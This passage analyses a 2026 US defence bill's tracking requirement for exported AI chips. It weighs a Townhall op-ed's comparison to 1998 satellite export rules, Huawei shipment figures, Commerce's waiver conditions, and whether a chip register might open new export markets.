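Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by someone who was in Congress at the time, compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded with satellites that had no American parts, known as "ITAR-free" after the US arms-export rules, and the American industry suffered. The writer fears that chip buyers will likewise turn to China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026,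 up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

The Huawei figures don't show that tracking reduces sales. Those shipments were inside China, where export controls already limited what American companies could sell, and they came before the tracking requirement. Evidence that buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf were choosing Huawei to avoid Nvidia's tracking would be much more persuasive. Nvidia's new software requirement may provide such evidence, since it applies to foreign cloud companies that could buy elsewhere.

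The satellite comparison is more worrying. Buyers left American suppliers for satellites that came with less trouble, even if those were no better, and a chip register could cause trouble too if false alerts kept delaying orders. The June text therefore requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. Commerce may waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

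Tracking could also increase sales. If Commerce knew that chips in a country were staying there, it could approve exports that it would now refuse for fear of diversion. The bill makes this possible but does not guarantee it, so a company deciding today whether to support a register knows more about its own costs than about which new markets might open.
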